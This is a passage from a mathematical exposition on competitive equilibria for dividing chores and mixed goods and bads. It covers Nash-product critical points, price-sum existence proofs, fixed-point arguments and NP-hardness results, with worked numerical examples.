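F is convex, so there is a plane through D* with all of F on one side. K(τ*) is part of F and is therefore on the same side. Only one plane through D* has all of K(τ*) on one side, and that is the plane tangent to the level surface of the product:

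Σ_i D_i/D*_i = n.

F contains profiles with arbitrarily high disutilities, so it must be on the side where the sum is at least n. Every feasible profile D therefore satisfies

Σ_i D_i/D*_i ≥ n.

In other words, D* minimizes the sum of disutilities in which agent i's weight is 1/D*_i. This has three consequences:

- D* is feasible. Because D* is in F, some feasible profile is no worse for anyone. If that profile differed from D*, its weighted sum would be less than n.
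- D* is efficient, for the same reason.
- D* has the largest product on the efficient frontier. If a profile has a product above τ*, we can shrink all its entries slightly and still have a profile in K(τ*), and therefore in F. Some division is then better for everyone, so the original profile is not efficient.

Prices now follow as they did for goods. For any division z, the weighted sum is

Σ_i D_i/D*_i = Σ_a Σ_i (d_ia/D*_i) z_ia.

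Each bad contributes separately to the weighted sum, so a division minimizes the sum only if each bad goes entirely to agents with the lowest ratio d_ia/D*_i. Any division that produces D* meets this condition, so it passes the test for a competitive division of bads. With prices p_a = min_i d_ia/D*_i, agent i earns Σ_a d_ia z_ia/D*_i = 1, and the prices add up to n. An equilibrium therefore exists.

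*Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* prints the inequality defining F the wrong way round in its linear proof. The inequality is correct in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*.

That second paper covers all convex disutilities for which doubling a bundle doubles its disutility. Individual ratios no longer determine the prices, so Bogomolnaia and colleagues first find prices at which no list of bundles with at least the same total pay has a smaller weighted sum. They then prove that everyone earns the same. Suppose agent i earned 1 and agent j earned 2. Halving i's bundle and making j's a quarter larger would keep their total pay at 3. But each agent contributes 1 to the weighted sum at D*, so their combined contribution would fall from 2 to 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, which contradicts the choice of prices. This step moves the two agents' earnings further apart, whereas the corresponding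 step for goods brings their spending closer together.

### The critical-point theorem

The last steps of the proof use only the fact that the tangent plane at D* has the whole feasible set on its upper side. They don't use the fact that D* has the largest product. Any other efficient profile with this property is therefore competitive as well, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that there are no others:

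*A disutility profile is competitive if and only if it is on the efficient frontier, all its entries are positive, and it is a critical point of the Nash product on the feasible set.*

A critical point is a profile D* for which all feasible profiles lie on one side of the plane Σ_i D_i/D*_i = n. Either side is allowed, so the theorem must also require D* to be on the efficient frontier. In the running example, (2, 2) is a critical point because D_1/2 + D_2/2 is at most 2 for every feasible profile, but it results from the most wasteful assignment of the chores.

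On the efficient frontier, the feasible set is on the upper side, where the sum is at least n. Suppose instead that the sum were at most n for every feasible profile. When agent i does everything, the sum is i's disutility for the whole pile divided by D*_i, so D*_i would have to be at least i's fair share. The equal split would then be at least as good for everyone as D*, and since D* is efficient, D* would have to be the profile of the equal split. But everyone does part of every bad in the equal split, so a linear sum can have its maximum there only if it is the same for all divisions. The sum would then be n everywhere, so the feasible set would still be on the upper side.

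A critical point on the frontier with positive entries is therefore competitive, at the prices given above.

For the converse, take a competitive division with disutilities D_i and prices p_a. We already know that all the disutilities are positive and that a bundle's disutility to agent i is at least D_i times what it earns. In any other division, let D'_i be agent i's disutility and c_i what i's share would earn at the same prices. Then

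Σ_i D'_i/D_i ≥ Σ_i c_i = Σ_a p_a = n.

The feasible set therefore lies on the upper side of the tangent plane, and the profile is a critical point. It is also efficient, as every competitive division is.

With different earning requirements B_i, the theorem holds for the product of D_i^{B_i}, and Brânzei and Sandomirskiy state it in this form.

### Following the product along the frontier

In the running example, we can check every efficient profile by starting at (0, 3), where agent 2 does everything, and gradually giving agent 1 more work. Agent 1 first takes over a. When agent 1 does a fraction x of a, the disutilities are x and 3 − 2x, and their product is largest at x = 3/4. Once agent 1 does all of a, they start on b. When agent 1 does a fraction y of b, the disutilities are 1 + 2y and 1 − y, and their product is largest at y = 1/4.

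The table also gives the rate at which agent 2 avoids disutility for each unit that agent 1 takes on, and D_2/D_1, the rate at which the product would stay the same.

| D_1 and D_2 | Relief for agent 2 per unit for agent 1 | D_2/D_1 | Product | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 2 | – | 0 | No |
| 3/4 and 3/2 | 2 | 2 | 9/8 | Yes |
| 0.9 and 1.2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.08 | No |
| 1 and 1 | 2 before, 1/2 after | 1 | 1 | Yes |
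| 3/2 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/8 | Yes |
| 3 and 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | No |

The product rises when the relief is less than D_2/D_1 and falls when it is greater. The product therefore rises from 0 to 9/8, falls to 1 at the corner, rises to 9/8 again and falls back to 0. The two local maxima and the corner between them are the three competitive profiles found earlier. At each end, one agent earns nothing and has D_i = 0, so that agent's weight 1/D_i is undefined.

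At (0.9, 1.2), the relief is too high. The tangent line there is D_1/0.9 + D_2/1.2 = 2, but the left side is about 1.94 at (1, 1), so part of the feasible set lies below the line, on the wrong side. At (1, 1), the tangent line is D_1 + D_2 = 2. The sum D_1 + D_2 is 3 at both ends of the frontier and 4 at (2, 2), so the whole set lies on or above the line.

If the same numbers are the values of goods, the feasible set is the same four-sided figure, but the efficient frontier is its upper right part, from (0, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, 0). Along this frontier, agent 1 first takes the good whose loss hurts agent 2 least per unit of utility agent 1 gains. Agent 2 loses half a unit for each unit agent 1 gains up to (2, 2), and two units after that. This rate rises as agent 1 gets more, while the ratio of agent 2's utility to agent 1's falls, so the two can cross only once. With bads, agent 1 first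 takes the chore that relieves agent 2 most per unit of disutility agent 1 takes on. As agent 1 takes on more, this rate of relief and the ratio D_2/D_1 both fall, so they can cross several times.

The same difference explains why the number of critical points changes for larger groups. With goods, the tangent plane separates the feasible set from the profiles with higher products, so a critical point on the frontier must be the overall maximum. With bads, both sets are on the same side of the plane, so the feasible set can touch this plane at one point and another tangent plane elsewhere.

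A corner isn't always competitive. Suppose agent 1 has disutilities of 6 for a and 1 for b, and agent 2 has 3 and 2. The frontier runs from (0, 5) through a corner at (1, 3) to (7, 0). Each unit of disutility added to agent 1 relieves agent 2 of 2 units before the corner and 1/2 after it. At the corner D_2/D_1 is 3, which is higher than both rates, so the product D_1D_2 keeps rising past it. The only equilibrium is at (3.5, 1.75), where agent 1 does all of b and 5/12 of a.

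A competitive profile can also be neither a local maximum nor a local minimum of the product along the frontier. This happens in Brânzei and Sandomirskiy's two-chore example, where agent 1 has disutilities of 1 and 8 and must earn 1, and agent 2 has disutilities of 1 and 2 and must earn 2. The disutility profiles (1, 2) and (3, 1.5) are both competitive. The product, here D_1 D_2², rises to 4 at the corner (1, 2), where its slope drops to zero, and then immediately rises again to 6.75 at (3, 1.5).

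Boodaghians and colleagues call these points local minima of the product over the feasible set, but in the running example only (1, 1) is a local minimum. The other two are saddle points, because the product falls in both directions along the frontier and rises towards the inside of the feasible set.

The profile with the largest product, D*, is never at a corner like (1, 1). At a corner, we could tilt the supporting plane slightly and still have all of F on one side. At D*, only one supporting plane is possible, because the smooth set K(τ*) fits inside F and touches the plane there. With two agents, D* is therefore in the interior of an edge, so the agents normally have to split a chore. The existence proof works whether or not the product is a good measure of fairness. In the running example, the two profiles with the largest product give all the gains from trade to one agent. Bogomolnaia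 and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the largest product to choose among equilibria.

### A balance condition instead of a best point

For bads, as for goods, the competitive profiles can be found from the set of feasible profiles alone. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call a rule with this property welfarist. For example, if two flatmates agree on how unpleasant washing up is relative to drying up, merging the two into one chore leaves the feasible profiles unchanged, so the competitive disutilities stay the same.

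For goods, the rule picks the profile with the largest product, but for bads it picks every efficient profile at which no reassignment makes the agents' percentage changes in disutility add up to less than zero. At (3/4, 3/2), a small transfer along the frontier raises one agent's disutility by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At (1, 1), any transfer raises one agent's disutility by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Several profiles can meet this condition, and the same agent may fare very differently across them.

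Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that this set of solutions also appears in bargaining theory. When the set of possible agreements is convex, John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the gains. Later work on non-convex problems arrived at a natural generalization, the critical points of the product among efficient agreements.

The condition that all disutilities are positive also explains the jump when a bad becomes harmless. In the earlier example with disutilities of (2, 1) and (0.01, 1), the competitive profiles are (1.5, 0.0075), (1, 0.01) and (0.505, 0.505). If we lower the 0.01 toward zero, the first two profiles remain competitive until they reach the axis where agent 2's disutility is zero. There they violate the condition, so only the third is left.

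### When someone cannot do a chore

The proof uses divisions in which everyone does part of every bad to show that F contains all profiles with high enough totals. This step fails if some agents can't do some chores at all. Boodaghians and colleagues, who treat such a chore as having infinite disutility, report that an equilibrium may then not exist and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. They credit both results to *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods*.

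Suppose agent 1 has a disutility of 1 for a and can't do b, while agent 2 has disutilities of 1 for a and 3 for b. Agent 1 can earn only from a, so a must pay at least 1. Agent 2 has to do all of b and will do so only if b pays at least three times as much as a, so b must pay at least 3. But agent 2 could then earn the required 1 by doing at most a third of b, so no equilibrium exists. The frontier runs from (0, 4) to (1, 3). It ends there because agent 1 has no more work to take on. The product is largest at (1, 3), but (0, 4) is on the wrong side of the tangent plane at that point, D_1 + D_2/3 = 2.

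An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if the agents and chores form separate groups in which every agent can do every chore in their own group, because the proof then applies to each group. In the example, both agents and both chores belong to one group because both agents can do a. Agent 1 can't do b, so the condition fails.

If an agent can't do a chore, entering a very high disutility for it restores the existence of an equilibrium, but the agent may still be assigned part of the chore. If agent 1's disutility for b is 100, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which agent 1 does all of a and 0.495 of b. Agent 1's disutility is then 50.5 and agent 2's is about 1.5. Raising agent 1's disutility for b further brings its share of b closer to one half.

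## Proving existence for bads from the set of normalised prices

We can also look for an equilibrium among prices instead of disutility profiles. Prices determine the least disutility each agent must bear to earn 1, and equilibrium prices are the critical points of a function of these amounts. With bads, this function has a maximum only if we require the prices to add up to n. Equilibrium prices already do once we set harmless bads aside, as we do here.

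### The price problem for goods

For goods, the approach works without the condition. Let β_i be the lowest cost at which agent i can buy a unit of utility:

β_i = min_a p_a/u_ia,

where a ranges over the goods that agent i values. The price problem is to minimize

Σ_a p_a − Σ_i log β_i.

In *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, Chaudhury and colleagues write this with β_i as a separate variable that must satisfy p_a ≥ β_i u_ia for every good. Raising β_i lowers the objective, so the best β_i is the highest the constraints allow, and the two forms are therefore equivalent.

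To see why equilibrium prices solve this problem, take any positive prices and any division that gives everyone a positive utility, and let c_i be the cost of agent i's share. Then U_i is at most c_i/β_i. Since log c_i is at most c_i − 1,

Σ_i log U_i ≤ Σ_i (c_i − 1 − log β_i) = Σ_a p_a − Σ_i log β_i − n.

For any prices and any division, the price objective minus n is therefore at least the logarithm of the Nash product. The two are equal only if every share costs 1 and gives the most utility that a budget of 1 can buy, in which case the prices and the division form an equilibrium. We already know that an equilibrium exists for goods, so the equilibrium prices minimise the price objective.

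Nothing in this problem sets the price sum in advance. Suppose the prices add up to P, and multiply them all by t. Each β_i is also multiplied by t, so the objective becomes

tP − n log t − Σ_i log β_i.

The objective's slope in t is P − n/t, which is zero when tP = n. The objective is lowest there, so the prices that minimize it add up to n.

### The same expression for bads

For bads, let β_i be the highest pay that agent i can get per unit of disutility:

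β_i = max_a p_a/d_ia.

Chaudhury and colleagues kept the expression Σ_a p_a − Σ_i log β_i but maximized it, and changed the constraint to p_a ≤ β_i d_ia. They derived this problem by analogy, because the duality theory that links the two problems for goods applies only to convex problems. They proved that the points satisfying the new problem's first-order conditions correspond one-to-one with the competitive equilibria.

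The table gives the value of the expression in the running example when both items have the same price.

| Price of each item | Goods (to be minimized) | Bads (to be maximized) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.62 | 9.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.77 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 3.39 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 16.78 | 15.39 |

The columns differ only by a constant, log 4, so both are lowest at a price of 1. For goods, this is the solution. For bads, prices of 1 and 1 also give an equilibrium, but every other price in the table gives a higher value. The expression has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the prices approach zero or infinity.

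Chaudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem using one chore and two agents, whose disutilities for it are 2 and 1. In the only equilibrium, the chore pays 2 and each agent does half. A method that increases an objective at each step will miss this equilibrium even if it starts very close, because the price either falls towards zero or rises forever.

### Holding the price sum at n

Requiring the prices to add up to n excludes both kinds of runaway prices. No price can be higher than n, and at least one must be n/m or more, where m is the number of bads. The first term of the expression is now constant, which leaves

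Ψ(p) = −Σ_i log max_a (p_a/d_ia).

Agent i's minimum disutility from earning 1 is 1/β_i, so Ψ is the logarithm of the product of these minimums. It is defined at any prices in the set, even if the agents' choices don't together form a division.

Ψ also has an upper limit. Doing all the bads would pay n and give agent i a disutility of Σ_a d_ia, so at least one bad pays n/Σ_a d_ia or more per unit of disutility. Earning 1 from that bad gives agent i a disutility of at most Σ_a d_ia/n, which is agent i's fair share. The product of the minimum disutilities is therefore at most the product of the fair shares, which is 2.25 in the running example.

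The condition excludes no equilibrium, since equilibrium prices already add up to n. It could still have introduced false solutions, because the objective can often rise further from a constrained maximum once the constraint is removed. Chaudhury and colleagues rule this out. At a solution of the constrained problem, each agent earns 1 from their best-paying bads, but the first-order conditions seem to allow the same fraction μ of every paid bad to remain undone. (A negative μ would mean too much work.) The bads pay n in total, so the undone work would be worth μn. But the agents also earn n in total, so μ must be zero.

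Other ways of fixing the scale would not work. If we set the price of a to 1 in the running example and maximize Ψ over the price of b, every price from 0 to 1/2 gives the same maximum, log 2, but equilibrium requires a price of exactly 1/2. At lower prices nobody wants to do b. The price-sum condition works because it weights each price by the supply of that bad, which is one unit. With other supplies, payment balance replaces it.

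### From a maximum to an equilibrium

We can now prove in three steps that an equilibrium exists.

First, Ψ has a maximum. The set of non-negative prices that add up to n is closed and bounded, and Ψ is continuous on it because no β_i can fall below 1 divided by agent i's fair share.

Second, no price is zero at the maximum. If a bad had price zero, we could raise its price to a small enough ε > 0 without making it one of anyone's best-paying bads. Multiplying all other prices by 1 − ε/n would keep the sum at n and shrink every β_i by that factor, so Ψ would rise by −n log(1 − ε/n), which is positive.

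Third, the prices at the maximum support a division. Let J_i be the set of agent i's best-paying bads. Change each price p_a at a proportional rate w_a, with Σ_a p_a w_a = 0 so that the sum stays at n. Then β_i changes at the highest rate among the bads in J_i, and Ψ changes at the rate

−Σ_i max_{a in J_i} w_a.

At a maximum, this rate can't be positive for any such price change.

Suppose the prices did not support an equilibrium. By the maximum-flow test for checking prices, there would be a group of s agents whose best-paying bads pay less than s in total. Call this total Q. Now lower the prices of those bads at a rate of 1 and raise all the other prices at a rate of Q/(n − Q), which keeps the sum at n. Each member of the group contributes −1 to the sum of the highest rates, and each of the other n − s agents contributes at most Q/(n − Q). The sum is therefore at most

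−s + (n − s)Q/(n − Q) = n(Q − s)/(n − Q),

which is negative because Q is less than s. Ψ would then rise, which is impossible at a maximum. The maximum therefore gives an equilibrium.

The argument uses only the first-order condition, so any positive prices that satisfy it are equilibrium prices. The converse holds too. If agent i earns b_ia from bad a in an equilibrium, those earnings come only from bads in J_i and add up to 1, so

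Σ_i max_{a in J_i} w_a ≥ Σ_i Σ_a b_ia w_a = Σ_a p_a w_a = 0.

*Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* proves this equivalence for unequal earning requirements and supplies, using a different argument that starts from the first-order conditions of the problem with separate variables β_i.

Maximising Ψ gives the same competitive profile as the earlier proof from the efficient frontier, apart from ties. At equilibrium prices, Ψ is the logarithm of the product of the agents' actual disutilities. The profile with the largest product on the frontier is competitive, so its prices are in the set, and no other equilibrium gives a higher value of Ψ.

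### The shape of Ψ in the running example

The agents' disutilities are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the prices are p_a and 2 − p_a, so Ψ depends only on p_a. The last column gives the total amount of each bad that the agents would choose to do.

| Pay for a and b | Minimum disutilities of agents 1 and 2 | Product | Ψ | Work wanted on a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 and 1 |
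| 1/3 and 5/3 | 1.2 and 0.6 | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0 and 1.2 |
| 2/3 and 4/3 | 1.5 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.12 | Can be 1 and 1 |
| 5/6 and 7/6 | 1.2 and 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.2 and 0.86 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 7/6 and 5/6 | 0.86 and 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.86 and 1.2 |
| 4/3 and 2/3 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.12 | Can be 1 and 1 |
| 5/3 and 1/3 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.72 | −0.33 | 1.2 and 0 |
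| 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1 and 0 |

Ψ rises to a peak at p_a = 2/3, falls to a local minimum at 1, rises to an equally high peak at 4/3 and then falls. These three points are the equilibria. Ψ has a corner at each peak, where one agent is indifferent between the two bads at those prices, and is smooth at the minimum.

The last column explains this shape. Kroer and colleagues use the fact that the slopes of a price function like this one give the agents' total demand. Where there are no ties, Ψ changes with p_a at a rate equal to minus the amount of a that the agents want to do. Moving uphill therefore means cutting the pay for work that too many agents want and raising it for work that remains undone, as in a labour market.

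This adjustment can still lead away from an equilibrium. At prices of 5/6 for a and 7/6 for b, agent 1 does only a and needs 1.2 units to earn 1. Cutting the pay for a makes agent 1 demand more of it, because the agent must still earn 1. The excess demand grows until the pay falls to 2/3, where agent 1 is willing to switch some of the work to b.

The same is true for larger groups. If each agent has only one best-paying bad, Ψ is locally a constant minus a sum of logarithms of prices, which is convex. When there are at least two bads, any such equilibrium is a local minimum on the price set, so at a maximum at least one agent must have more than one best-paying bad.

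### Fixed-point proofs

Economists often prove that an equilibrium exists with a fixed-point theorem. Chaudhury and colleagues note that the arguments Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used for general markets in 1954 can be adapted to bads. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point, which is a point that the map sends to itself. Kakutani's theorem allows the map to assign a set of points to each point, as long as each set is non-empty and convex and the map's graph is closed. The proof for bads uses Kakutani's theorem because an agent has many best shares when several bads are equally good choices at the given prices.

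*Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* constructs such a map. With equal budgets and agents who can all do every bad, it has a simple form. The map takes a list of prices p and shares z. It replaces the shares with best shares at p and raises the price of any bad that remains undone under z:

q_a = p_a + max(1 − Σ_i z_ia, 0).

The proof then rescales the new prices to the original sum. At a fixed point, the shares are best shares for the prices, and rescaling cancels any increase in the prices. No price can be zero there, because nobody would do a bad with a zero price, so its price would rise. If some of a bad were left undone, the agents would have to do too much of another, since their total earnings equal the sum of the prices. The price of the first bad would then rise relative to the price of the second, so the prices wouldn't be fixed. The agents must therefore do exactly the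 available amount of each bad.

The price-sum condition gives the bounded, convex set that the theorems require. Without it, a continuous map, such as one that adds 1 to every price, can lack a fixed point. The shares also need a limit. Since at least one bad has a price of n/m or more, no agent needs more than (m/n)(d_max/d_min) units of a best-paying bad, where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest disutilities. In the running example, the limit is 2 units.

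For goods, an agent may want an unlimited amount of a good whose price is zero, but a limit on the shares can handle this, and buying nothing always fits the budget. For bads, a single price of zero is harmless, because agents can earn from other bads. But if the pay for every bad that an agent can do falls towards zero, the agent needs more and more work to earn 1, and at zero no amount is enough. The agent then has no best share, so the map is undefined.

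Fixed-point proofs apply to much wider classes of preferences than the proof from Ψ. Bogomolnaia and colleagues say that earlier theorems already imply that an equilibrium exists for collections of goods and bads, including Andreu Mas-Colell's work on preferences that can be satiated. An agent is satiated when they would not prefer any other share, as when someone who dislikes every item receives nothing. These theorems require continuous, convex preferences, but agents don't have to prefer more of an item. Mas-Colell's work also includes the parsimony requirement.

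Bogomolnaia and colleagues call their own proof constructive because it identifies an equilibrium as the solution of a specific problem. A fixed-point proof doesn't identify a particular equilibrium, and repeating the map may not lead to one. In the running example, if the agents choose their best shares at prices of 1.5 and 0.5, the price step gives the equilibrium prices of 1 and 1. But from 1.1 and 0.9 it gives about 1.14 and 0.86, which are further from that equilibrium.

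### Agents who cannot do some bads

All these arguments depend on every agent being able to do every bad. An agent with infinite disutility for a bad earns zero per unit of disutility from it, so the price-sum condition no longer guarantees that everyone can earn something.

*Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* gives two small examples with equal budgets. The product columns show the product of the two agents' minimum disutilities, and Ψ is the logarithm of this product.

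| | Example without an equilibrium | Example with two equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's disutilities for a and b | 1 and ∞ | 1 and 3 |
| Agent 2's disutilities for a and b | 1 and 2 | ∞ and 1 |
| Product when a pays 0.1 | 10.53 | 0.83 |
| Product when a pays 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Product when a pays 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product when a pays 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Product when a pays 1.9 | 0.28 | 5.26 |

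The first example is the same as the earlier one without an equilibrium, except that agent 2's disutility for b is 2 instead of 3. The pay for b still can't be high enough to attract agent 2. The product falls steadily as a's pay rises, so Ψ has no critical point. It also has no maximum, because agent 1's minimum disutility grows without limit as a's pay approaches zero. There would be an equilibrium if agent 2's disutility for b were 1 or less, since agent 2 would then be willing to do b when the pay for each bad is 1.

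In the second example, Ψ has no maximum either, because agent 2 can't earn anything when b pays nothing. But there is still an equilibrium at the local peak, where a pays 1/2 and b pays 3/2, and another at the local minimum, where both pay 1.

With equal budgets, an equilibrium is still guaranteed when agents and bads form the separate groups described earlier, in which agents can do every bad in their own group and none outside it. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* calls this Condition 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the second example has equilibria without meeting it.

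With several groups, the proof from Ψ needs a price-sum condition for each one. If a group has k agents, the prices of its bads must add up to k. Suppose agent 1 can do only a and agent 2 only b. Requiring just p_a + p_b = 2 would let either price approach zero, and Ψ would have no maximum. The two group conditions set both prices to 1, which are the equilibrium prices.

Very high disutilities come close to this situation. Suppose each agent has a disutility of 1 for one bad and L for the other, with opposite preferences, as in the running example, where L is 2. The peaks of Ψ are at p_a = 2/(L + 1) and p_a = 2L/(L + 1), and the product at each is (L + 1)²/(4L). When L is 10, the price of a is about 0.18 at one peak and 1.82 at the other, and the product is about 3. As L grows, the peaks move towards the ends of the price set and their height grows without bound. In the limit, only the equilibrium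 at the minimum between them remains.

### Agents who start with unequal bundles of bads

Condition 1 is not enough if each agent begins with some of the bads and must earn the value of that bundle. In an example from *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods*, agent 1 starts with all of a and half of b but can do only a. Agent 2 starts with the other half of b and can do only b. At any positive price for b, agent 2 must earn the value of half of b, so agent 2 does half of it and nobody does the rest. If the price of b is zero, agent 2 does none of it.

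Suppose instead that agent 2 starts with a tenth of a and agent 1 with the other nine tenths. Agent 1 must earn 0.9p_a + 0.5p_b and should do all of a, so the price of a must be five times the price of b. If prices add up to 1, as in the paper, the price of a is 5/6 and the price of b is 1/6. Agent 2 then has to earn 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, which is the price of b. If agent 2 started with only a hundredth of a, the price of b would fall to 1/51. The price of b approaches zero as agent 2's share of a does, and there is no equilibrium when that share is zero.

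The paper's Condition 2 requires that we can get from any group to any other by following arrows. An arrow leads from one group to another if, for each bad in the second group, someone in the first group starts with some of it. The original example fails this condition because agent 2 starts with none of a, so no arrow leads from agent 2's group to agent 1's. Together, Conditions 1 and 2 guarantee an equilibrium.

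*Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2022) keeps Condition 1 but states the second condition in terms of individual agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first starts with at least one bad that the second can do, and the arrows must again connect everyone to everyone else. When there are several agents, each must therefore start with something. If everyone starts with 1/n of every bad, there is an arrow between every pair of agents, so only Condition 1 matters.

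Condition 2 prevents the undefined choices described earlier. Prices of 1 for a and 0 for b add up to 1, but if agent 2 starts with a tenth of a, it has to earn 0.1 from a bad that pays nothing. The proof therefore uses a smaller price set, in which the pay for each group's bads must also equal what that group's agents have to earn. If all the bads in a group paid nothing, its agents would have to earn nothing, so everything they started with would have a price of zero. That includes some of every bad in any group that their arrows lead to. Following the arrows, every price would be zero, but the prices must add up to 1.

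Raising the prices of undone bads can upset the balance between groups, so the map keeps the new price ratios within each group and adjusts the group totals. Each group's total must equal the value of what its agents start with, which is a sum of fixed fractions of all the groups' totals. This calculation is a continuous map from lists of totals to lists of values, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a list that it leaves unchanged. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *On the Existence of Competitive Equilibrium with Chores*, describe the whole proof as an application of Brouwer's theorem nested inside Kakutani's.

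### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

When some agents can't do some bads, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even with equal budgets. To prove this, *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a division of bads. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

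Each variable becomes a copy of the example with two equilibria. Prices of 1 and 1 stand for true, and prices of 1/2 and 3/2 stand for false, so k variables give 2^k combinations. Each clause adds four agents and three bads, and each false alternative forces up the pay for one of those bads. If all three alternatives are false, the total pay for the three bads is slightly more than the four agents have to earn, so some of the work remains undone. If every clause has at least one true alternative, there are prices at which all the work gets done. The division therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution.

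These agents must earn different amounts, but rescaling turns the amounts into whole numbers. We can then replace an agent who must earn 5, for example, with five identical agents who must each earn 1.

The proof also shows that the problem stays hard for approximate equilibria in which agents still choose their best shares and earn exactly the required amount, but only slightly more than 11/12 of each bad has to be done. For goods, Gale's condition gives a fast test that is both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium to exist. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that no such test can exist for bads unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

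## Dividing goods and bads together

An inheritance can include both a house and its mortgage, and colleagues may have to share out both popular and unpopular tasks. Agents can also disagree about whether an item is good or bad, as when one divorcing partner wants to keep the dog and the other would dread it. Dividing the goods and the bads separately would rule out useful trades, such as taking on more of the debt in return for more of the house, so the equal-budget rule divides everything at once. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (2026) traces the study of divisible goods and bads together to Bogomolnaia and colleagues, who proved that an equilibrium always exists. Later work has mostly studied how to compute one.

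### Signed prices and three possible budgets

A single budget now has to cover both what agents pay for goods and what they earn from bads, so bads have negative prices. In the definition by Bogomolnaia and colleagues, an equilibrium consists of a division, a price for each item and a common budget β, which is 1, 0 or −1. Each agent's share must meet two conditions:

- It gives the agent the highest utility of all bundles y with Σ_a p_a y_a ≤ β.
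- It is the cheapest of the bundles that give this utility.

If at least one agent likes an item, its price is positive, because that agent would otherwise want an unlimited amount of it. If everyone dislikes the item, its price is negative, because otherwise nobody would take it. The only other items are harmless bads, whose price is zero, as before.

Suppose agent 1 values a at 1 and b at −2, while agent 2 values a at −2 and b at 1. Each item has someone who likes it, so both prices are positive. If each agent has a budget of 1 and each item costs 1, agent 1 buys a and agent 2 buys b. Nobody pays for an item they dislike, so the result would be the same if each −2 were −200 or 0. More generally, a competitive division stays competitive if an agent lowers their value for an item they don't receive. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call this independence of lost bids.

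Agents can also take on bads to pay for goods. For an agent who likes at least one item, let r_i again be their highest utility per unit of money and s_i their lowest disutility per unit of pay. *Computing Competitive Equilibria with Mixed Manna* (Garg and McGlaughlin, 2020) calls these ratios "bang per buck" and "pain per buck". If r_i were higher than s_i, the agent could always gain by doing more of the bad and spending the pay on the good, so no share would be best. An equilibrium therefore requires r_i ≤ s_i.

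If the agent spends G on goods and earns E from bads, their utility is at most r_i G − s_i E, and G − E can't exceed the budget β. Their highest possible utility is therefore r_i when β = 1, 0 when β = 0, and −s_i when β = −1. They take both goods and bads only if r_i = s_i.

### Why agents must choose the cheapest of their best bundles

The cheapest-bundle rule matters most for agents who like nothing. In the earlier example with values of (6, 2) and (0, −1), prices of 3/2 and 1/2 allowed agent 2 to spend a budget of 1 on two thirds of item a. Agent 2 would be just as well off with nothing, which costs less, so the rule excludes this division. Only the efficient division remains, in which agent 1 buys everything at prices of 3/4 and 1/4.

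The rule also completes the proof that competitive divisions are efficient. Suppose another division were at least as good for everyone and better for someone. No agent's new share could cost less than their old one, because they would then have chosen it instead. Any agent who is better off would need a share that costs more. The new shares would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because both divisions contain the same items. The proof fails for the wasteful division because agent 2 can get the same utility for less.

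Garg and McGlaughlin avoid the waste differently. When the goods outweigh the bads, they give a budget of 1 to each agent who likes something and 0 to everyone else, and require all agents to spend exactly their budgets. Agent 2 then can't buy any of a. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna*, give each agent an equal share of every item, so each budget is (1/n) Σ_a p_a and its sign depends on the prices. Agents who like nothing still need separate treatment under this convention, because agent 2 would buy two thirds of a again if they had to spend half the value of both items.

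### Positive, null and negative problems

Only agents who like at least one item can gain from a division. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists and that every problem belongs to one of three types. The type determines the budget.

| | Positive | Null | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is possible | All k agents gain and nobody loses | Everyone gets zero, but nobody can gain unless someone loses | Someone loses in every division |
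| Budget | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Competitive utilities | Positive for the k agents, zero for the others | Zero for everyone | Negative for everyone |
| How to find them | Maximize the product of the k agents' utilities | Find a division that gives everyone zero | Find the critical points of the product of disutilities where everyone loses, on the efficient frontier |
| Price sum | k | 0 | −n |

Every problem belongs to one of these types. Suppose that in some division one agent gains and nobody loses, but another agent who likes an item gets zero utility. An agent who gains can take on a little of someone else's bad, or give up a little of a good, and still gain. Repeating such transfers makes all k agents gain, so the problem is positive.

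The budget's sign explains why agents gain or lose together. If the budget is 0 or 1, anyone can afford to take nothing, so nobody ends up with a negative utility. If the budget is −1, everyone ends up with a negative utility. If an agent had a utility of zero or more, doubling their share would be at least as good for them and would cost −2 or less, so their original share wouldn't be the cheapest of their best bundles.

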